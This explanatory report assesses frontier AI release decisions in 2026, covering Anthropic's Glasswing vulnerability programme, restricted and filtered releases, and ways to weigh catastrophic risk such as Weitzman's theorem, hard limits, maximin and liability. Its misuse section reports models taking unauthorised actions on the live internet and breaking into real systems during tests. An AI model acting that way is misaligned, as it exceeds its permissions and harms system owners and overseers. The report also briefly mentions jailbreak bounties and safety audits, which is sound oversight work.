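Between those dates, maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week while about 150 new reports arrived each week. Reports without a known repair roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports are probably wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the total without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic may also miss unannounced repairs. Even so, Anthropic says some maintainers asked it in May to slow down.

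The partners probably repaired their own software faster than volunteers did. But if they had managed only the open-source rate of 12 percent in the earlier example, restricted release would have been better than no release only if it raised the chance of a leak by less than 1.2 percentage points.

The flaws also turned out to be less serious than the model had judged. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. In May, independent reviewers had rated 62.4 percent of the flaws they checked high or critical. An assessor should therefore have discounted the "thousands of high-severity" flaws in the April announcement by roughly two fifths.

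Outsiders disagree about how to read the totals. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts only 217 repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It took the number from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while Anthropic's dashboard gives 629. Poireault (2026) repeated the lower number in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity of VulnCheck had found a similar mismatch in September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that some of the criticism is sound and some misreads Anthropic's figures, and adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

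In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made the same complaint about secrecy in June. He welcomed the discoveries but called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to hide unrepaired flaws, but it could have published how many flaws each partner had repaired without helping attackers much. Those numbers would have filled the most important gap in the account.

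In October Anthropic offered maintainers a free scanner that sends them reports with proposed repairs (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). This could speed up repairs, but VulnCheck objects that maintainers must still check whether the flaws are real. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the scanner's reports by early November. They had decided that 19 did not describe security flaws, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

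In Moore's terms, flaws found and repaired are outputs, and the outcome is fewer successful attacks. There is little evidence on whether successful attacks have fallen. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. VulnCheck thinks this low number casts doubt on how dangerous the flaws were. The number could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of the programme.

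### Misuse and accidents

Anthropic has reported almost no misuse of these models by outsiders. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it was an attempt at distillation, not a cyberattack. The report presents selected cases from Anthropic's own monitoring, so it can't rule out misuse that the company failed to notice.

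Attackers made progress without Mythos. In May, as Resilient Cyber reported, Google said with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication. It was the first documented case of its kind. An account of the harm from general release should therefore include only attacks beyond those that criminals could already carry out with other models.

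The clearest harm came from the models themselves, a source that the April table leaves out. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because of a mistake in setting up a test. Anthropic had warned in the April system card that Mythos Preview might take reckless steps to finish a task. An assessor who read that warning could have added a line for harm caused by the model itself. That line would have applied even under "no release", because developers test models that they never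 sell.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Gemini 4 Argon

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differed only in their filters. Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners, had no cybersecurity filters. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

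Releasing Fable 5 was a fourth option that the April table doesn't include. Ordinary users got most of the model's abilities and defenders kept access to the dangerous ones, although biologists lost access to useful help. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to do something like this, so a careful assessor could have added a column for "restrict now, release with filters later". At the invented rate of $100 million a month, the nine weeks between the two announcements cost users about $200 million.

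On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop them. A week later it said its safeguards were robust enough for general release. People in an external bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour), though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. This is fairly good evidence, but without dates for the tests, outsiders can't tell what changed in that week.

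The US government's order of 12 June then tested how quickly Anthropic could withdraw the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for some partners, including those abroad. The table's correctability line should therefore include the harm to defenders who lose a tool while they still have flaws to fix.

In October, six months after the first partners got access, Anthropic again widened access to the more dangerous abilities by opening three tiers that security professionals could apply to. This dealt with part of the fairness problem.

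Like Anthropic, Google chose on 30 September to withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and restrict access to it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is only weak evidence that Anthropic was right in April, because Google was a Glasswing partner and had seen Anthropic's approach first-hand. It does show that developers now treat restricted release as a normal option.

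The value of such a restriction depends on how long competitors take to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reportedly had similar hacking ability, was on general sale with its own safeguards by 9 July, three months after Anthropic's announcement. Open-weight models took longer. Aspen Digital reports that the UK's AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, to be four to seven months behind the frontier. At about 23 repairs a week, open-source maintainers would fix roughly 300 flaws in three months and 700 in seven, but Anthropic had already reported more than 5,000. A developer that restricts a model to give defenders a head start would probably protect more people by paying for repairs than for further searches.

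## Does the account still work when a release could cause a catastrophe?

The earlier worked example counted gains to users and losses to workers but left out any chance of a catastrophe. Once an assessor includes that chance, it can outweigh everything else in the account, and nobody can measure it well for a frontier model. The account can still show who might be hurt and what people would gain, but assessors can no longer rely on its total to decide whether the release should go ahead.

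### How one number takes over

Suppose a release would bring the public $20 billion in benefits, after subtracting ordinary harms, and might cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The release breaks even when

*p* × $100 trillion = $20 billion,

which makes *p*, the probability of the catastrophe, 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. All these figures are invented. Suppose also that experts' estimates of *p* run from one in a million to one in a hundred.

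| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | +$19.9 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | −$80 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | −$980 billion |

Better evidence about the benefits would hardly help. Doubling them would only move the break-even probability from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500, while the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. Describing the risk in words instead of numbers doesn't help either. Anthropic rated some of its risks "very low but not negligible", which one reader might take to mean 1 in 100,000, where the release passes, and another 1 in 1,000, where it fails badly.

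An assessor might average the highest and lowest estimates. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives a net loss of $480 billion. The geometric mean, which is halfway between them when counting in powers of ten, is 1 in 10,000, which gives a net gain of $10 billion. The ordinary average is the right one for someone who thinks one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which. The pessimist's estimate largely determines that average. Even if the assessor gave the optimist a 98 percent chance of being right and the pessimist 2 percent, the release would do no better than break even.

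Experience can't establish in time that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. If every release carried the same independent risk, it would take about 15,000 releases without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 5,000. A hundred such releases would rule out only risks above about 3 percent per release. Actual releases provide even weaker evidence, because each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

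Small risks also add up, even when each release passes the test above. A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe has an expected net gain of $10 billion. A hundred such releases would have an expected net gain of about $1 trillion, but the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 percent. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would not, but assessors who look at one release at a time never ask the public whether it accepts the combined risk.

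### What the account takes for granted

Ordinary cost–benefit reasoning assumes that people can recover from their mistakes. A government that approves a hundred sensible projects can expect the gains from the good ones to outweigh the losses from the bad ones, but only if no single failure could wipe out the gains from all the others. The BBC Trust could have recovered from a mistake about the iPlayer, but in the example here, one failure would cancel the benefits of 5,000 successful releases.

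Being able to withdraw the model doesn't help if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. Compensation fails too. In the earlier example, users could have paid everyone who lost out and still been better off. Here, the entire $20 billion would come to $2,000 for each person killed, and it would have to go to their relatives.

Finally, Moore's method relies on citizens to judge the result and remove officials who did badly. Many of the victims might live in countries that had no say in the release, and the dead can't vote or sue. Survivors might be unable to get compensation because the company responsible had gone bankrupt, or because nobody could prove which model helped cause the disaster.

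### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists debated a similar question about climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argued that cost–benefit analysis can fail when an extreme outcome is possible and nobody knows how likely it is.

The argument is about the "tail" of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare and extreme outcomes. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, probability falls so quickly as outcomes become more extreme that an analyst can safely ignore everything beyond some point. In a fat-tailed distribution, probability falls more slowly, and the outcomes beyond that point may matter more than the rest.

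Weitzman showed that uncertainty can turn a thin tail into a fat one. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but the analyst must estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the possibility that the curve is wider than it looks produces a Student's *t* distribution, which is almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. More data make the difference smaller, but no finite amount removes it.

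Weitzman also assumed that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable, without limit, as people get poorer. In the model, as disasters get worse, their probability shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows, so there is no limit to how much people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

A simpler example with deaths shows how the rarest, deadliest disasters can dominate the expected toll. Each disaster in the table is ten times as deadly as the one above it. In one case it is one-fifth as likely as the one above, and in the other it is one-twentieth as likely.

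| Deaths | Probability (5 times less likely each step) | Expected deaths | Probability (20 times less likely each step) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| 100 million | 1 in 25,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 250 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 125,000 | 8,000 | 1 in 8 million | 125 |

With the faster fall in probability, the total would never exceed 2,000 expected deaths, no matter how many rows the analyst added. With the slower fall, the last row contributes more than the other three together, and an analyst who ignored everything rarer than 1 in 10,000 would miss 12,000 of the 15,000 expected deaths. To choose between the two cases, the analyst would need evidence about disasters that have never happened.

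Weitzman kept the model's answer finite by setting a minimum below which consumption could not fall. The minimum depends on something like the value of a human life, but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times a person's annual consumption, the analyst has to consider losses of up to 99 percent of consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, up to 99.9 percent. Weitzman thought nobody could be confident about the right figure, even though the policy advice might depend on it.

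The theorem doesn't apply equally to every frightening possibility. Weitzman thought a disaster from genetically modified crops much less likely than a climate disaster, because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes. He was also less worried about asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change, a judgment he called "little more than raw intuition". An assessor of a frontier model in 2026 has neither a long natural record of similar trials nor a known rate of disasters for reassurance. The theorem is irrelevant to a small model that only transcribes speech, because the damage it could do is obviously limited.

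### The replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

Nordhaus mainly objected to Weitzman's assumption that extra consumption can become infinitely valuable. Under this assumption, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in a hundred billion billion. Nordhaus found this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them would be extremely expensive.

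He also looked for evidence of fat tails in the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half surprisingly often, mostly in poor countries and often because of war. But the worst collapses were rare enough that the theorem would not apply unless people were much more averse to risk than they normally appear. This evidence is useful for wars and depressions but weaker for a new kind of global disaster, because each of those countries could still trade with, or get help from, a mostly intact world.

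Nordhaus distinguishes problems where the best policy eventually settles as the analyst considers rarer events from problems where it keeps changing. In his example, officials decide how far from an earthquake fault to allow building. If planning for a once-in-a-century earthquake means a distance of 100 metres, and planning for rarer ones hardly changes it, officials can stop there. If the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy. The case in the table where probability falls faster does settle, although nearly half the expected deaths still come from the rarer disasters.

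Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise argues that letting the value of extra consumption rise without limit makes little sense. With a limit, the expected value is finite even if the tail is fat. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one, depending on the limit, the damage and people's aversion to risk. Proving that a risk has a fat tail therefore doesn't establish how cautious to be.

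These replies are convincing about the infinite result, which doesn't arise in the AI example because the catastrophe costs a fixed $100 trillion. They help less with the practical problem that the answer depends on how bad the worst case is assumed to be. If the assessor decided that the worst case was the death of all eight billion people, at the same $10 million each, the break-even probability would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4 million. Weitzman had already warned that anyone can replace infinity with a large number, but the answer will then depend on a number that "we really do not understand".

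Nordhaus also noted that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but contains no policies. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, the chance of being hit by one should not affect what anyone does. An assessor of an AI release likewise needs to know both how large the chance of a catastrophe is and how much the decision would change it.

### The study of gain-of-function research

The US government once commissioned a public analysis of a similar problem. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how dangerous strains might arise in nature. An accident could in principle start a pandemic. In October 2014 the government paused federal funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of a January meeting of the National Science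 Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government (NSABB, 2016).

The National Institutes of Health hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study that compared research on modified viruses with research on ordinary ones, so it measured marginal risk rather than the total risk of working with dangerous viruses.

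The study team quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of theft and deliberate misuse, and assessed the benefits separately. Analysts can model an accident as a chain of events that starts with a mistake in the laboratory. Thieves choose their targets and adapt to the defences, so the frequency of past thefts is a poor guide to the risk. The benefits, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of an epidemic, depended on discoveries that scientists had not yet made. The team considered whether safer research could produce the same benefits, but it didn't convert benefits and risks into a common unit.

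Even for accidents, the team found that too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes to predict reliably how often someone would be infected. It was better able to judge which experiments were riskier than others. Such comparisons help set priorities, but they aren't enough to settle a calculation like the one above. An experiment ten times as dangerous as another might carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, depending on the other experiment's risk.

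According to NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015), the advisory board's working group considered the study together with existing policy, the ethical issues and the views of interested groups. In May 2016 the board concluded that most gain-of-function research did not need new oversight. It recommended an extra review before funding for the small share of projects that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reviewers would ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether there was a safer way to answer the same question.

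The process was open, but few people could have checked the work. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and chose to examine only the chapter on accidents. An AI company that published an equally long account a week before a release would have even less reason to call it transparent.

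In December 2017 the government adopted a review process along the lines the board had suggested and ended the pause. In 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and, in the meantime, to suspend federally funded research they considered dangerous. The study had not produced a lasting agreement on how much risk was acceptable.

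It did help the board separate a small group of worrying experiments from a much larger group of ordinary ones, and that is probably the best model for AI. An assessor who can't say whether a release has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe may still be able to say that it needs stricter treatment. But the original pause lasted more than three years, and AI companies usually decide on releases in weeks.

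### Hard limits before weighing

One way to repair the account is to apply hard limits like Sarker's before weighing the benefits, as Norway does for the safety of modified organisms. But someone still has to decide whether a release breaks the limit. If the rule is "no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe", the assessor needs the same missing probability as before. A rule can avoid this by using a testable condition. For example, a government could prohibit general access to any model that gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction unless its filters have survived a set number of hours of attack by outside experts. It could prohibit publishing such a model's weights altogether. Officials would need a rough idea of the risk to write these rules, but they could write them before a company had a finished model and customers waiting for it.

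In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against requiring companies to persuade outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors could refuse every such model, but Westover expects them to face heavy pressure to approve and to rely on unprincipled judgements, so dangerous models would be released with their approval.

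Westover also thinks a limit on deployment may come too late. Efforts to slow down should start early because they may work less well than expected. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it releases anything, and a company that must stop once its model looks dangerous has less reason to run tests that might reveal the danger. Westover would slow research directly, for instance by barring companies from using models made in the previous six months for AI research. That rule doesn't require estimating the probability of catastrophe for each model, but it doesn't help a company decide which of its finished models to release.

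Hard limits are more vulnerable to the objection that refusing to release a model also carries risk. Suppose the model would help researchers contain epidemics, and so reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 1 in 1,000. That would save 10,000 lives on average. If the model itself had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe of the same size, it would cause 5,000 deaths on average. A limit of 1 in 5,000 on that chance would still block the release.

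A hard limit is partly meant to keep such benefits out of the decision, since developers have a reason to exaggerate them. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. If the benefit comes mainly from a few hundred public health laboratories, the developer can give them the model and still refuse general release.

### Numerical limits, as for reactors and aircraft

Nuclear and aviation regulators use explicit probabilities. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work with a target of no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Aviation authorities generally expect any failure that would crash a large airliner to happen less than once per billion flight hours.

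Engineers estimate these numbers by dividing a system into parts. If a pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and a backup pump fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both will fail once in 10,000 times. That estimate is too low if a single event can disable both pumps. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

Regulators can also check the estimates against experience. Commercial reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years, roughly, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores. That is about one damaged core per 4,000 years of reactor operation, well above the American target, although these reactors had different designs and operated under different rules. Regulators learned from each accident, and most of the world's reactors were unaffected.

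*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites two proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI, but also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier systems. Unlike a nuclear plant, a language model has no pumps or other parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards may also fail together, since one prompt could get past both the model's training and a separate filter. For now, an estimate that a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would be mostly opinion.

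A numerical limit could still help control the risk that accumulates across releases. Suppose a government capped the combined chance of catastrophe from a year's frontier releases at 1 in 5,000. If it expected twenty releases, it could allow each a 1 in 100,000 chance. Companies would have to argue over shares of a fixed total, and none could claim that its contribution was too small to matter. Even if the estimates were poor, the government would have to state how much risk it was accepting on the public's behalf.

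Engineers also set some safety goals without probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A similar rule for AI could require that no single broken safeguard make a model usable for a catastrophe. Auditors could test this by switching off each safeguard in turn and trying to get past the rest. They might miss an attack that defeats all the safeguards, but they would not need to estimate how often people would attempt attacks.

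Numerical limits can also make people overlook the dangers of the alternative. A country that makes reactors too expensive to build may burn more coal, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. A limit on AI releases would need to account for what people will use instead, especially if the likely substitute is a foreign model with weaker safeguards.

### Precaution aimed at catastrophes

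The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the broad form of the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to prevent possible harms even without firm evidence. He points out that it can forbid every option. For example, keeping a drug off the market to avoid side effects could harm patients who then go without treatment.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and other work, Sunstein defends a narrower version for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule called maximin. He adds that they must consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates serious dangers of its own.

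Of the repairs considered here, maximin relies least on the missing probability. In the example, the worst result of releasing the model is 10 million deaths, and the worst result of refusing is the loss of $20 billion in benefits. Maximin therefore favours refusal. The lost benefits are like an insurance premium of $2.50 for each person in the world.

But regulators still need some estimate of probability. Someone with enough imagination can connect almost any product to a catastrophe, so regulators need a minimum level of plausibility. They also need a rough idea of the likelihood to judge whether a precaution costs too much. Without one, they could spend Nordhaus's $10 trillion to avoid an asteroid that will almost certainly never arrive.

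The rule gives no clear answer when refusal could also lead to a catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is "reckless". If a dictatorship with the most advanced AI could do as much damage as a badly designed model, both options have a terrible worst case. But this argument is much stronger against giving up AI development than against withholding one finished model. A company that limits a model to selected defenders for six months keeps the technology and does not give up its lead.

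### Liability and insurance

A government could also make developers pay for the harm their models cause and leave them to judge the risk. No official would need to know the probability of harm, and developers may understand their models better than any regulator does.

This works only for losses that the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases the model in the example, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The public's expected loss is $20 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $200 million, a hundredth as much. If it expected to make $300 million from the release, its shareholders would expect to gain by taking the risk.

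Compulsory insurance would help a little. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion, and in return the law limits their liability. That amount would cover less than 0.02 percent of a $100 trillion loss. An insurer would also need an estimate of the missing probability to set a premium, although it would at least lose money if its estimate was too low. Insurers often exclude or cap risks they can't price.

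The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company took a risk of something much worse. The company would then pay for part of the uninsurable risk while the company still existed and people could still sue. This works only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe and juries recognise them as warnings.

Liability law is also lopsided, because it can make a company pay for harm it causes but usually not for failing to help discover a cure. It probably works best for large harms that a company could pay for, such as shutting down a chain of hospitals, with stricter rules for anything bigger.

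### How much one company's restraint achieves

A developer that follows any of these rules may have to hold back, and the value of holding back depends on what happens in the meantime. In late November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks that figure is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic was continuing its other research during those weeks.

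Measures that slow research directly would do more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

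| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one company's pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before using new models for AI research | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

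These estimates come from one group's models, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. They also concern training and research, not the release of a finished model. Withholding a model could prevent more misuse than a training delay, because criminals would have no access to it. But it could do less to reduce dangers from AI-automated research, because the company would still use the model internally.

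A competitor's plans to release an equivalent model make a developer's decision less important, but under the account they don't make restraint pointless or release any more justified. Suppose the competitor will release in three months, and that the risks and benefits in the original example build up evenly over a year. Waiting for the competitor would avoid a quarter of the risk but also lose a quarter of the benefits, so the break-even probability would still be 1 in 5,000.

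Catastrophic risks make joint limits more important. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger, and no single company's delay in these estimates comes close to that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Until then, Lifland supports giving governments the power to block releases, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products. Lifland accepts that governments' decisions will involve contested judgement calls.
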